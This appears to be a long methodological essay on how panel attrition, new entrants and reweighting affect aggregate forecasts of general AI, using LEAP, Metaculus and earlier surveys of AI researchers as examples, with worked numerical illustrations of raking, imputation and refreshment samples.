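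Another reason the reassuring result for expected inflation may not carry over to AI dates is that forecasts of general AI can differ by decades. In early 2004, almost all the economists expected inflation between 1% and 2%, so replacing one with another could hardly move the median. If people also hold their opinions about AI for years, the dates would behave more like the economists' uncertainty than like their inflation forecasts.

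Matching people also becomes harder as the period grows. In 2004, the survey's staff considered creating a panel of everyone who had answered continuously since the start of 1999, but nobody had. An organiser can instead match the people in each survey with those in the next and add up the changes, but each change then describes a different set of people. Over the decades that some AI questions stay open, the first and last sets might have nobody in common.

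### LEAP's matched panel

The Forecasting Research Institute made one such comparison with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the summer of 2025, and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked members how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. Members answered using the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Each member divided 100% probability among the levels, which gives an expected level for each member.

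The institute then compared the same people's answers in Waves 1 and 8. This matched panel has 264 experts and superforecasters. The institute reports the public's results separately.

| Group | Mean expected level, Wave 1 | Mean expected level, Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The comparison includes only people who answered both times, so the rise cannot have come from forecasters joining or leaving. The matched experts and superforecasters gave higher answers the second time.

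The institute reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level. If those percentages describe the 264, the counts are about 195, 40 and 29. The large rises and falls nearly cancel out. If they averaged a level and a half in each direction, they would have raised the mean by only 0.06, so most of the increase must have come from smaller upward revisions among the other 74%.

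Forecasters' choices of the most likely level also shifted. Among matched experts, the share who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters' most common choice was "technology of the decade" in Wave 1 (38%), but "technology of the century" by Wave 8 (43%).

Some of the individual changes are probably noise, since a person who divides 100% among several levels twice in one week may give different answers. Hillygus and Snell describe how Christopher Achen reanalysed early American election panels and attributed much of the apparent instability in voters' preferences to unreliable questions. Such noise largely cancels in a mean, but it inflates the number of people who seem to have changed their minds. Analysts need at least three answers from each person to estimate how much of the movement is noise.

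### What the non-returners had said

The matched means can also help reveal whether people who left LEAP started with different views. If the mean for everyone in Wave 1 was F, and a share m didn't return, the non-returners' mean was

S₁ − (S₁ − F) / m

Suppose that 30% of the experts didn't return, and that the mean was 7.80 for the full group and 7.86 for those who returned. Those who didn't return must then have averaged 7.66. A difference of only 0.06 between the two published means would therefore reflect a gap of 0.20 between the experts who stayed and those who left, as large as the experts' whole revision over nine months.

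Murphy and colleagues report that experts in the full Wave 1 group gave, on average, 32% to level 9 or above and 16% to "technology of the year" or below, which leaves 52% for levels 7 and 8. If the 32% was divided between levels 9 and 10 as it was in Wave 8, and the whole 16% was at level 6, the group's mean could have been anywhere from 7.58, with the 52% all at level 7, to 8.10, with it all at level 8. With 30% of the experts missing, the non-returners' mean could have been anywhere from 6.9 to 8.7, so we can't tell from these shares whether they had expected more or less impact than the returning experts.

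The published average for the larger group changed less than the matched results might lead readers to expect. Experts gave levels 9 and 10 a combined average of 32% in Wave 1 and 35% in Wave 8 (24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10). That rise of three percentage points reflects both revised forecasts and changes in the group's membership, so the matched means are better evidence that opinions changed.

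### What a matched panel cannot show

A matched panel measures how much the people who stayed changed their minds, and those who left may have changed by a different amount. The 264 people in LEAP's comparison were willing to keep answering questions about AI for most of a year. Those who left may have revised their forecasts less if they lost interest, or more if they went to work on AI full time. The comparison also excludes anyone who joined after Wave 1, so it can't show what a newly recruited group of experts would think. Hillygus and Snell note that separate samples drawn at each date can do better than a panel when new entrants to a population have unusual opinions.

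Taking part may change what stayers think, an effect survey researchers call panel conditioning. A LEAP expert who answered all seven earlier surveys at the pace of the first three would have spent about five hours on them before starting Wave 8. They would have read background material on AI, written explanations for their forecasts, and answered questions on robotics, the economy, security and AI research. An otherwise similar expert who left after Wave 1 would have completed only the first survey. If the work made stayers more aware of how fast AI was improving, part of their 0.20 rise would come from belonging to the panel.

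Panelists could also have learned what the others thought. The institute published the Wave 1 results in November 2025, including the finding that the median expert expected a technology of the century. By Wave 8, more experts and superforecasters had chosen that level, and the gap between the two groups' means had shrunk from 0.36 to 0.17. Movement towards a published consensus could explain this, but so could both groups responding to the same news, if the superforecasters, who started lower, had further to rise. Convergence alone doesn't easily explain why the experts' mean, already the highest, rose further.

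The public's small change suggests that repeated surveying doesn't push everyone's answers up by the same amount. But members of the public typically spent less time on each survey than experts or superforecasters, so the surveys may have affected them less.

The economists' survey gives some evidence that practice improves accuracy. Clements found that newcomers' probability forecasts for inflation were less accurate than regulars', especially if he assumed that newcomers took several surveys to learn the task. The evidence weakened once he allowed for lasting differences between individuals, which suggests that regulars did better partly because they were better forecasters to begin with. Clements also distinguishes learning the task from conditioning, since people can get better at forecasting without earlier surveys having changed their opinions.

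A rotating panel makes conditioning easier to detect. Organisers bring in groups of members at staggered dates, so at any time some have answered many surveys and others only one or two. All of them have lived through the same AI news, so events can't explain a difference between new and experienced members. Attrition still could, because the experienced members are the ones who didn't quit.

Attrition could affect how one of LEAP's AGI questions resolves. In Wave 8, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Suppose 45 of 100 panelists think AGI has arrived. If 15 of the other 55 leave, those 45 become a majority of 53% of the remaining 85, even though nobody has changed their mind and AI is no more capable.

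### What Metaculus's dates can and cannot reveal

Metaculus's question on general AI has no matched panel, so it is hard to tell why its median has moved by years in both directions since early 2025. The roughly 400 people who have joined since then could account for nearly all of the movement or hardly any of it, depending on how many earlier forecasters revised their forecasts after the newcomers arrived, and the published medians don't show how many did.

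Recency weighting can also move the median by changing the weights of people who stay, a cause that the three-part split leaves out. Suppose that 100 people have each given a single date. The 20 oldest forecasts are for 2030 and the 80 newest are for 2050, so the weighted median is 2050. The 20 people who chose 2030 then reaffirm their forecasts. Under Metaculus's published formula, those forecasts become the newest and have about 69% of the weight, so the median moves to 2030 even though nobody joined, left or changed their mind.

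A forecaster's date can also move later just because time passes. Someone who thinks general AI has the same chance of arriving in each coming year will always give a median date the same number of years away. Each year without general AI therefore moves their date a year later, even if their view of AI hasn't changed. Part of a shift towards later dates could come from stayers who are only keeping their forecasts current.

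The published median and the number of forecasters can sometimes rule out newcomers as the main cause of a shift. Suppose the median moves by two years in the week after a major AI release, while the total rises from 1,900 to 1,905. The five newcomers would have about 6% of the weight. Even if they all gave extreme dates in the same direction, they could move the median only to about the 47th or 53rd percentile of everyone else's forecasts. Unless those forecasts had a wide gap near the median, most of the movement came from people who had forecast before. Some of them would have changed their minds, but others may have returned after years away or reaffirmed an old forecast, and the total doesn't show how many did each.

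User-level records could show whether forecasters changed their minds or the crowd changed. Engelberg and colleagues recommend plotting each forecaster as an arrow from their old answer to their new one. In their plot of American economists' forecasts before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001, nearly every arrow pointed towards lower growth, while the economists' uncertainty moved in both directions. An analyst with Metaculus's individual forecasts could draw such arrows around an AI release, marking newcomers and reaffirmations separately. If most of the arrows pointed towards earlier dates, the forecasters had changed their minds. If the arrows were short and pointed both ways while the median moved by years, most of the movement came from new forecasters or changes in how forecasts were weighted.

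## What reweighting can repair

If half of a panel's economists have left and all of its computer scientists remain, an analyst can count each remaining economist twice. This restores the balance between the two fields without the analyst having to contact those who left. It restores the original group's average forecast only if the remaining economists now think like the ones who left. Other ways of repairing an aggregate from existing records depend on similar assumptions and differ mainly in what the analyst needs to know about the missing forecasters.

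### Raking

Murphy and colleagues describe raking as a standard approach in public polling. The analyst adjusts the weights until the respondents match the target crowd on one characteristic, then on the next, and repeats the process until they match on all of them.

Suppose 100 people answer a survey. Forty are academics in North America, 20 are academics elsewhere, 30 work in industry in North America and 10 work in industry elsewhere. In the target crowd, half are academics and 60% live in North America. The analyst first weights by field, counting each academic as 50/60, or 0.83, of a person and each industry employee as 50/40, or 1.25. The weighted sample still has too many North Americans, and correcting for region slightly upsets the balance between the fields.

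| Stage | Academics | North Americans |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 60% | 70% |
| After adjusting for field | 50% | 70.8% |
| After adjusting for region | 51.1% | 60% |
| After adjusting for field again | 50% | 60.1% |
| Target | 50% | 60% |

Raking is convenient because it needs only totals for the target crowd, not a record of each missing forecaster. It works if the people who answered gave, on average, the same forecasts that similar people who didn't answer would have given.

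Raking can also leave combinations of characteristics wrong. If a quarter of the target crowd works in industry outside North America, the weights in this example still give that group only about 18%, although the totals for field and region are both right. This matters if people in that group have unusual views.

### Weighting by the chance of staying

Organisers know much more about people who left a panel than about people who never joined. They have the leavers' old forecasts, written explanations and time spent on each survey. Inverse-probability weighting uses these records to estimate each person's chance of staying, then weights each stayer by 1 divided by that chance.

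Suppose 60 members of a panel wrote long explanations in the first wave and 40 wrote short ones. By the next wave, 48 of the long writers (80%) remain, but only 16 of the short writers (40%). Weighting each remaining long writer by 1.25 and each remaining short writer by 2.5 makes the groups count as 60 and 40 people again. If the remaining long writers' forecasts average 2040 and the remaining short writers' average 2050, the weights move the mean from 2042.5 to 2044.

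When there are many characteristics, an analyst usually estimates each forecaster's chance of staying with a logistic regression, a statistical model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome. The weights remove the bias if the model is about right, everyone had some chance of staying, and attrition is ignorable given the recorded characteristics.

The weights grow as a panel ages. If people of a given type have an 80% chance of staying in the panel at each wave, they have only a 21% chance of staying through seven waves, so each one who remains must represent nearly five people.

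### Filling in missing forecasts

Imputation keeps absent forecasters in the calculation by estimating what they would say now. If someone last said 2060, and stayers who also said 2060 have since moved to 2054 on average, the analyst enters 2054 for the absent person. This works if leavers have revised their views in the same way as stayers who had made similar forecasts. A platform that leaves dormant forecasts in its aggregate is in effect using a cruder form of imputation, which assumes that absent forecasters haven't changed their views.

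Some panels have many missing forecasts to fill in. *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments* (2020) uses the European Central Bank's survey of economic forecasters, in which none of the 103 participants between 1999 and 2019 answered every round. The researchers kept only the 18 who never missed more than four rounds in a row. They filled gaps in the first round with the average of the available forecasts, then divided the forecasters into five groups by accuracy. In each later round, they replaced each missing forecast with the average for that forecaster's group, then updated the groups.

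That rule would work poorly for AI timelines. Nobody has an accuracy score for forecasts of general AI, and two people with equally good records on other questions can disagree by decades about when it will arrive. Giving one of them the other's forecast would erase that disagreement.

Imputed forecasts can also make an aggregate look too precise. If 60 people answer and an analyst fills in the other 40, the calculation has 100 numbers but only 60 current opinions. Multiple imputation deals with this by filling each gap several times with different plausible values and including the variation between the results in the margin of error. It does not help if all the values come from forecasters who stayed and who think differently from those who left.

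### What unequal weights cost

Unequal weights make an aggregate noisier because it depends more on fewer people. Suppose 60 people remain from a panel of 100, and an analyst counts 50 of them once and the other 10 five times each. The weights add up to 100, but the effective number of forecasters is

100² / (50 × 1² + 10 × 5²) = 33

If all their forecasts vary by about the same amount, the standard error of the mean is 34% higher than it would be with 60 equal weights. That increase may be acceptable if reweighting removes a large bias, but not if the 10 people forecast much like everyone else. Analysts often cap the largest weights to limit the noise, which brings back some of the bias.

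Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, had to make large adjustments to their survey of economists. Only 26% of the 69 respondents had at least 21 years of experience, compared with 57% of the economists they had set out to sample. Matching that one characteristic would give each of the more experienced economists a weight of about 2.2 and everyone else about 0.58, which would reduce the effective sample size from 69 to about 46. They weighted on experience and continent. They left their other groups unweighted because the samples were smaller, and they advise readers to treat those results as describing only the people who took part.

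Reweighting can't help when everyone of a certain type has left. If staff of leading AI companies make up 18% of the target crowd and none of them remain, there are no forecasts from that group to weight. The analyst can redefine the target crowd to exclude them or merge them with a similar group, such as other industry employees. Karger and colleagues similarly merged geographic groups, combining everyone outside North America and Europe. Merging works only if the combined groups think alike, and the analyst can't confirm that from the data when one group has no members left.

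An organiser would at least notice if every employee of a leading AI company dropped out, but would find it much harder to notice if everyone who had recently decided that general AI was two years away did so, because no record identifies them.

### How LEAP reweights its experts

The Forecasting Research Institute uses raking to weight LEAP's experts so that they resemble the people it originally set out to invite in years of experience, age, gender, continent, education, employment at a top AI lab and ties to effective altruism. It also gives computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy researchers each a quarter of the total weight as a group. People it invited later or found through referrals receive weights too, but their characteristics don't affect the targets for the weighting.

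| Characteristic | Target | Wave 1, no weights | Wave 1, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Works at a top AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| Average age | 40 | 37 | 40 |
| Average years of experience | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| Men | 77% | 78% | 78% |
| Lives in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| Postgraduate degree | 75% | 77% | 79% |
| Industry professional | 25% | 23% | 25% |

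People with ties to effective altruism were twice as common among respondents as among invitees, and staff of top labs were less than half as common. Weighting removed most of both differences but moved the share with postgraduate degrees slightly further from its target. Raking run to completion would have matched every target, so the institute may have limited the weights or calculated them for a slightly different set of people.

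The definition of a tie to effective altruism is deliberately broad. It includes people whose employer has received funding from the movement and anyone whose work focuses on AI safety, whether or not they consider themselves effective altruists. The group may therefore contain a wide range of views on when general AI will arrive.

This reweighting corrects mainly for experts who never took part, and less for members who dropped out later. Fewer than a tenth of the 4,013 experts on the institute's full list of potential participants had completed a survey by the end of Wave 3, so most of the missing people had never been members. If the institute recalculates the weights for each wave, they will also correct for some later attrition, such as young members leaving more often than old ones. But the weights don't use leavers' answers from earlier waves, which are the most useful information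 the institute has about them.

### How far the weights can move a forecast

A large difference in who answers can shift the mean only modestly. Suppose the 28% of respondents with ties to effective altruism all say that general AI will arrive in 2035, and everyone else says 2050. The unweighted mean is 2045.8 and the median is 2050. Reducing the first group's weight to 14% leaves the median unchanged and moves the mean to 2047.9, only 2.1 years later, although the two groups disagree by 15 years.

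Other corrections could cancel part of that shift. If staff of top labs also said 2035 and had no ties to effective altruism, raising their share from 8% to 18% would move the mean 1.5 years earlier. The two adjustments together would move it by about seven months, so a small overall change can result from larger corrections in opposite directions.

Murphy and colleagues measured the effect of reweighting on each question as the weighted median minus the unweighted median, divided by the standard deviation of the forecasts. For experts, the median effect was zero in each of the first three waves, and effects on individual questions ranged from −0.38 to 0.28 standard deviations. If experts' dates for general AI had a standard deviation of 15 years, an effect of −0.38 would move the median almost six years earlier.

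Most effects were much smaller than that. The middle half of effects ranged from about −0.09 to 0.01 in Waves 1 and 3, and were all zero in Wave 2. Rounding probably explains some of the zeros. If many experts answer 20%, the median can stay at 20% even when the weights change a lot.

### Why a small change is weak evidence of a small bias

Murphy and colleagues conclude that reweighting leaves their main findings unchanged. Reweighting has little effect whenever the groups being adjusted have similar average forecasts or are already about the right size. Either can be true even if the people who left a group thought differently from those who stayed, so the panel could still be biased.

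Suppose a panel has 50 academics and 50 industry employees. In each field, 25 people expect general AI in 2035 and 25 expect it in 2055, so the mean is 2045. Then 15 people in each field who expect it in 2055 lose interest and leave. The remaining 35 in each field average 2040.7. Weighting by field doesn't change this mean, because both fields lost the same number of people. The published mean is therefore more than four years earlier than the original panel's.

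LEAP could have the same problem. Its four kinds of expert make similar forecasts, so adjusting their shares was unlikely to change the aggregate much. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the characteristics they weight on may not capture all the variation in opinion, and that attrition may affect LEAP's ability to track changing views.

The results are still somewhat reassuring about the differences the institute measured. The panel had twice the expected share of effective altruists, but halving that group's weight made no meaningful difference to the aggregate results, which makes it less plausible that their overrepresentation distorted the forecasts. This check doesn't cover people who left because AI had come to seem dull or urgent to them.

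The effect of reweighting also varies by question, even with the same respondents, so testing it on one question is a poor guide to its effect on another. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues forecast annual economic growth of 2.5% in both 2030 and 2050, with or without weights. But when they assumed rapid AI progress, the same weights lowered their median forecast for the share of American adults in the labour force in 2050 from 58% to 55%.

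### Weighting on earlier forecasts

An obvious improvement is to weight on what people forecast before anyone left. In the panel of academics and industry employees, counting each of the 20 remaining people who expected general AI in 2055 as 2.5 people returns the mean to 2045. An analyst can do this by raking with the earlier forecast as another characteristic, or by using the earlier forecast to estimate each person's chance of staying. Real forecasts vary more than those in this example, so a sensible approach is to group them into ranges, such as before 2035, 2035 to 2050, and later.

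The institute could use Wave 1 answers on AI's impact by 2040 to weight the experts who answered in Wave 8. For a question first asked in a later wave, it could use earlier answers to a related question. For example, someone who once expected AI to matter as much as agriculture probably expects AGI sooner than someone who expected it to matter as much as credit cards. The accuracy of the correction would depend on how closely answers to the two questions are related.

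Weighting on earlier forecasts can't correct for invitees who never answered, because those people gave no forecasts. An analyst would still need to weight the first wave by age, employer and other known characteristics so that it resembles the full group of invitees, and could then use the first wave's forecasts to correct for later departures.

Weighting on earlier forecasts still fails when people leave because they have changed their minds, like the researcher who moved from 2045 to 2029 and then quit. If 20 experts once said 2045 and ten of them did the same, counting each of the remaining ten twice would give an average forecast of 2045. The actual average across all 20 would be 2037.

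This problem is likely to grow with time. An answer from last month is a good guide to what someone thinks today, but an answer from 2020 may be a very poor one. Adding people's later revisions and comments to the records would help with anyone whose views shifted gradually before they left, but not with someone who changed their mind after their last survey.

### Accuracy weights when forecasters come and go

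The methods above are meant to recover the target crowd's current view. A reader who only wants the most accurate forecast might prefer to weight forecasters by their past accuracy, and economists have studied how to do this when a panel's membership keeps changing.

In a fixed panel, an analyst can use least squares to find the weights that would have brought the combined forecast closest to past outcomes. With 40 forecasters, this requires well over 40 past surveys that all of them answered. *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts* (Capistrán and Timmermann, 2009) starts from the problem that real surveys rarely provide such records. *Discussion of "Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts"* (Zhu, 2010) objects to dropping everyone with gaps because this throws away useful information.

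Capistrán and Timmermann propose two solutions. One is to take the plain average of whoever answers and correct it using the average's own record. Suppose inflation turned out to be 2% when forecasters' average was 2%, and 3% when their average was 4%. The line through those results is

outcome = 1 + 0.5 × average forecast

so a new average of 3% becomes a forecast of 2.5%. The analyst has to estimate only two numbers, however many people come and go. The other solution is to fill in the gaps and then apply ordinary combination methods to the completed panel. It uses an expectation-maximisation algorithm, which repeatedly estimates the missing forecasts from the relationships between forecasters, then re-estimates those relationships from the completed data.

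Capistrán and Timmermann tested their methods in simulations and on several macroeconomic variables. Zhu thought the paper had shown how the simple correction could work. However, the correction could become wrong if the forecasters who leave or join tend to lean the same way. If the average forecast was too high because a few members expected high inflation, and those members leave, the old correction will push the new average too low.

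Johnson and colleagues offer a more elaborate solution for the European survey. They keep an estimate of each absent forecaster's view and update it using the answers of people whose forecasts usually move with that forecaster's. If two economists have tended to make similar errors and one is missing, the other's answer is some evidence of the missing one's likely view. The method was more accurate than equal weighting, which is often hard to beat, and gave better estimates of uncertainty, especially when many forecasters were coming and going. The researchers had nearly 25 years of inflation forecasts, and their main analysis used the 16 most frequent respondents out of more than 130.

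General AI will arrive at most once, so there is no such history to learn from. An analyst would have to use other questions, and few long-horizon AI questions have resolved. Weights based on small samples are very unreliable. Suppose two equally skilled forecasters each have three resolved questions, and their weights are inversely proportional to their average squared errors. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, one forecaster will get more than 2.3 times the other's weight about half the time, by chance. With 30 questions each, that ratio falls to about 1.3.

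Attrition makes the problem worse because leavers and joiners have shorter records than people who have stayed throughout. An analyst can sensibly pull uncertain weights towards the average, but then most of the people with weights far above the average will be long-standing members.

There is some evidence that weighting forecasters by accuracy would not change long-term AI forecasts much. Murphy and colleagues cite an analysis of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament by Kučinskas and colleagues, who found no correlation between short-term accuracy and long-term beliefs. Weighting participants by short-term accuracy would therefore probably have left the tournament's average long-term forecasts about the same.

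Murphy and colleagues found a similarly mixed pattern among 832 members of the public in LEAP, whom they split in half by accuracy on 24 earlier questions about near-term events. Across 68 forecasts about AI, the more accurate half expected less progress than the other half on 28% and more on 22%. The difference was not statistically significant on the rest.

LEAP should eventually provide better evidence, because many of its questions resolve in 2027 and 2030. The institute can also score forecasters who left, since their forecasts remain on record. But each survey has only five or six questions, so someone who left after Wave 1 will have made very few forecasts, some of which will not resolve until 2040.

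## What asking people again can repair

Reweighting cannot recover the view of the researcher who moved from 2045 to 2029 and then quit, because she never recorded the change. An organiser could find out by asking her. But if only people who still care about the question reply, their new forecasts may represent the original crowd no better than the old aggregate did.

Organisers can collect current forecasts in several ways, or try to keep forecasters from dropping out. These designs differ in what they identify, meaning what an organiser could work out with enough data and without making assumptions about the missing forecasters.

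| Design | What it identifies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask everyone again | The present views of people who reply | Most people may ignore the request |
| Pursue a random sample of leavers | Leavers' present average, if nearly all of the sample answers | Some will stay silent |
| Offer a one-click "I still hold this" button | Which old forecasts are definitely current | People who don't click may or may not still agree |
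| Add a refreshment sample | The population's present view and, by subtraction, the leavers' | New people can refuse too |
| Pay or remind people so that they stay | The present views of people who would have left | It comes too late for those already gone |

### Asking everyone or pursuing a few

Suppose 1,800 people have given a probability that general AI will arrive by 2040. The 200 who are still active average 45%, and the other 1,600 are dormant. If each dormant forecaster's current estimate could be anything from 0% to 100%, the current mean for all 1,800 lies between 5% and 94%.

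The easiest remedy is to email all 1,600. If 320 reply and their forecasts average 30%, the organiser still doesn't know what the other 1,280 would forecast, so the mean for the whole group could be anywhere from 10% to 81%.

The organiser could instead choose 160 of the 1,600 at random and pursue them with repeated messages, phone calls and payment. Suppose 120 answer, and they also average 30%. Because the organiser chose them at random, they can stand for all the dormant forecasters, and the estimate for the whole group is

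(200 × 45 + 1,600 × 30) / 1,800 = 31.7%

This assumes that the 40 people who stayed silent would also have averaged 30%. If they would all have said 0%, the sample of 160 averages 22.5% and the whole group 25%. If they would all have said 100%, those averages are 47.5% and 47%. The follow-up produces 120 answers, compared with 320 from the mass email, but it narrows the range from 71 percentage points to 22 because the width depends on the share of people who stay silent.

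Even though the range is wide, the active group's 45% is unlikely to be right for all 1,800 people. For it to be right, the 40 people who didn't answer would have to average 90%, three times the average of those who did.

If the dormant forecasters' answers have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, sampling error gives the 31.7% a 95% margin of error of about 4 points. For a question that asks for a date, the same follow-up would place the whole group's median between the 36th and 64th percentiles of the answers when each of the 120 people is counted ten times.

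### Hurried answers and prompted opinions

Someone who has ignored a question for five years may give a number in thirty seconds to end the phone call. Careless answers distort a mean only a little if they scatter evenly around what people would say after more thought, but they distort it more if they cluster. Suppose 30 of the 120 people say 50% because it is an easy answer, and the other 90 average 23.3%. The 120 still average 30%. If those 30 would have agreed with the others after more thought, the estimate for the whole group should be 25.7%, six points lower.

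An organiser can record how long people take to answer and let them say they have no current view. If half the forecasters who left choose that option, the organiser should report it, because any aggregate of current views then leaves out part of the original crowd.

Asking people again can also lead them to form a new opinion. Omar, who forgot about the site after forecasting 2045, might read about AI for an hour before replying and settle on 2032. That is the right answer for a reader who wants to know what the original crowd would forecast if everyone were still taking part, since active forecasters read the news too. But it would be poor evidence that Omar had changed his mind before the email arrived.

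A request for a new forecast can influence the answer. If it includes the current aggregate, some people will probably copy it. If it shows people their old forecasts, some may update less than they would have without seeing them.

One-click confirmation will also tend to understate how much opinion has changed, because agreeing takes less effort than revising. Suppose 100 dormant forecasters last said 2045. Half still agree and half would now say 2035, so their present average is 2040. If 30 of those who agree click the button and only 10 of the others enter a new date, the 40 fresh forecasts average 2042.5. The button is still an easy way to find people like Ruth, who agrees with her old forecast.

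### AI researchers who answered twice

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports the main attempt to ask AI forecasters again. In 2019, the team recontacted all 352 people who had answered a 2016 survey of AI researchers. As far as the team knew, nobody had done this before for forecasts of AI progress. Eighty-four people replied (24%), and the team could match 49 of them with their earlier forecasts. The question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast of these 49 people gave a 50% chance of this by 2062 when they answered in 2016, and by 2076 when they answered in 2019.

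The 14-year shift was not statistically significant, and it depended on how the question was asked. Twenty-seven of the 49 people said how many years it would take to reach a given probability. Their median answer for a 50% chance fell from 47 years to 40, which moves the date from 2063 to 2059. The other 22 gave probabilities for fixed periods, and their median for the next 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. The apparent move towards later dates therefore came from the second group, whose change was statistically significant when Zhang and colleagues tested it separately.

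The returners had also given slightly later dates in 2016 than the respondents as a whole, whose combined forecast was 2058 by the same method. Comparing that 2058 with the returners' 2076 would overstate the change by four years.

A possible reason is that only 14% of the people who replied in 2019 had an undergraduate degree from Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't. Researchers who had studied in Asia gave earlier dates than those who had studied in North America in both surveys, although the 2019 difference would not be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. When Zhang and colleagues analyzed all the recorded characteristics together, none significantly predicted who replied. This result doesn't show what the missing people thought in 2019. Without matched forecasts from 86% of the original respondents, there is no bound on the group's present median.

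Zhang and colleagues also invited 2,652 people who had published at either of two leading AI conferences in 2018. They received 524 replies (20%), and 289 people gave usable forecasts. Those forecasts had a combined date of 2060, 16 years earlier than the returners' date, which might suggest that the returners no longer represented their field.

But the two groups answered different questions. The new people forecast when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That standard is easier to meet than one covering every task, so their date might have been earlier even if both groups held the same views. The new sample was also not fully representative, since 80% of those who replied worked in academia, compared with 68% of those who didn't. Zhang and colleagues could have separated the effect of the question from the effect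 of attrition by giving a random half of the new people the 2016 wording.

### New samples of AI researchers since 2016

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, repeated the 2016 survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and published the 2024 results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them. Researchers saw a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey.

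Portfolio describes a new list of invitees and doesn't mention matching people with their earlier answers, so it gives no sign that AI Impacts surveyed its earlier respondents again as a group. Some people probably answered more than one round anyway, because researchers often publish at the same venues year after year. If AI Impacts can identify them, it may already have a matched panel larger than the 49 people from 2019.

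AI Impacts thinks its sample probably underrepresents researchers at leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it uses. A researcher who joins one of these companies and stops publishing can drop off the invitation list without ever refusing a survey. If such people also tend to leave panels because they are busy, a new sample based on publications would miss many of the same people as an ageing panel.

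### What new recruits reveal about leavers

A good refreshment sample, newly drawn from the same population as the panel, can show what leavers now think without anyone contacting them. Suppose 60% of a panel remains, and 55% of those who remain expect general AI before 2040. That group is 33% of the original panel. If 45% of the refreshment sample expects general AI before 2040, leavers who expect it must make up the other 12% of the original panel. Since leavers are 40% of the panel, 30% of them now expect general AI before 2040.

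This works even when people leave because they have changed their minds, as long as the new sample includes people like them. But it requires a fairly large sample, because the subtraction magnifies errors. With 200 new people, the margin of error is about 7 points for the population and 17 points for the leavers. If 120 leavers answered directly, their margin would be about 8 points.

A refreshment sample does not show which leavers changed their minds, since the new people gave no earlier forecasts. To estimate this, *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* uses a model that assumes people's present opinion affects their chance of leaving in the same way regardless of their earlier forecast. The assumption fails if people leave because their opinion has changed. In simulations where the assumption failed, the model overestimated how closely people's later answers followed their earlier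 ones.

The article applies the method to an American election poll from 2007 and 2008. In October 2008, 65.0% of the 1,715 panel members who answered had given a lot of thought to the candidates, compared with 72.2% of 461 new people. The model estimates that 78% of the panel members missing from that wave were highly interested. Earlier election panels had tended to keep politically interested people and lose the others. This poll may have done the reverse because it paid extra to members who had been slow to reply, who were usually less interested in the campaign.

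A simpler possible explanation for the same figures is that the new sample was the biased one, because people uninterested in politics may have been reluctant to start a political survey a month before the election. An AI panel that recruits new members just after a famous AI release could have the same problem.

Many panels replace people who leave with similar people, but a panel can become unrepresentative even if the replacements match the leavers on traits such as age. Mellon, in *How Fresh Is the British Election Study Internet Panel?*, gives the example of a panel that replaces young leavers, who were mostly bored by politics, with young people who have an average level of interest. The bored replacements then leave too, and after many rounds the panel has the right number of young people but too few who are bored by politics.

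The British Election Study, which surveys voters and is unrelated to AI, checked for this in the 16th wave of its online panel. It drew 18,217 of the wave's 37,959 respondents afresh from the members of the polling company YouGov, whether or not they had taken part before. Support for the Conservatives was 11.7% in the fresh sample and 12.1% in the full one. The differences Mellon reports on voting, turnout and European Union membership are all 0.7 percentage points or less.

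These differences understate the gap between the fresh sample and everyone else, because the fresh sample makes up nearly half of the full one. A difference of 0.7 points implies a gap of about 1.3 points. Many of the fresh respondents had probably taken earlier waves, and all had remained members of YouGov's own panel. Even so, the results suggest that a panel with careful replacement can stay close to a new sample for years. YouGov's sampling and weighting accounted for how much attention people paid to politics. An AI panel would probably need to do the same for attention to AI.

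A sample of new forecasters would also need a population to draw from. The Forecasting Research Institute could draw new people from its list of potential LEAP experts. Metaculus's forecasters recruited themselves, and nobody has a list of the people who might have joined them in 2020, so following up a random sample of leavers is more practical there.

### Reminders, calls and payments

Some of the best evidence on preventing attrition comes from a French online panel that sends members a monthly 20-minute survey on social topics. In *Give them a call!*, Palat, Elie and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 1,919 members to receive either email reminders alone or email reminders plus a phone call if they had missed the previous one or two surveys.

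| Member's recent record | Response with email only | Response with email and phone |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the last survey | 90.2% | 89.6% |
| Missed one survey | 45.0% | 62.9% |
| Missed two in a row | 28.1% | 44.1% |

The 853 calls took 57 hours of staff time and cost €855. Palat and colleagues estimate that the calls produced 137 additional answers, at about €6.20 each. LEAP pays an expert far more, $166.67, for each survey. But the organisers didn't phone anyone who had missed more than two surveys in a row, so the experiment can't show how well calls would work on someone who stopped forecasting in 2021.

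Persistent follow-up can keep people in a study for years. Alrababah and colleagues still had 63% of the 3,003 Syrian refugees in their study after four and a half years. Their interviewers called each person up to ten times in a round, then asked relatives or friends for a newer number. The first three or four attempts added the most people, and attempts after the fifth or sixth added few. In the final round, the interviewers reached 27% of respondents on a different number from the one recorded at the start.

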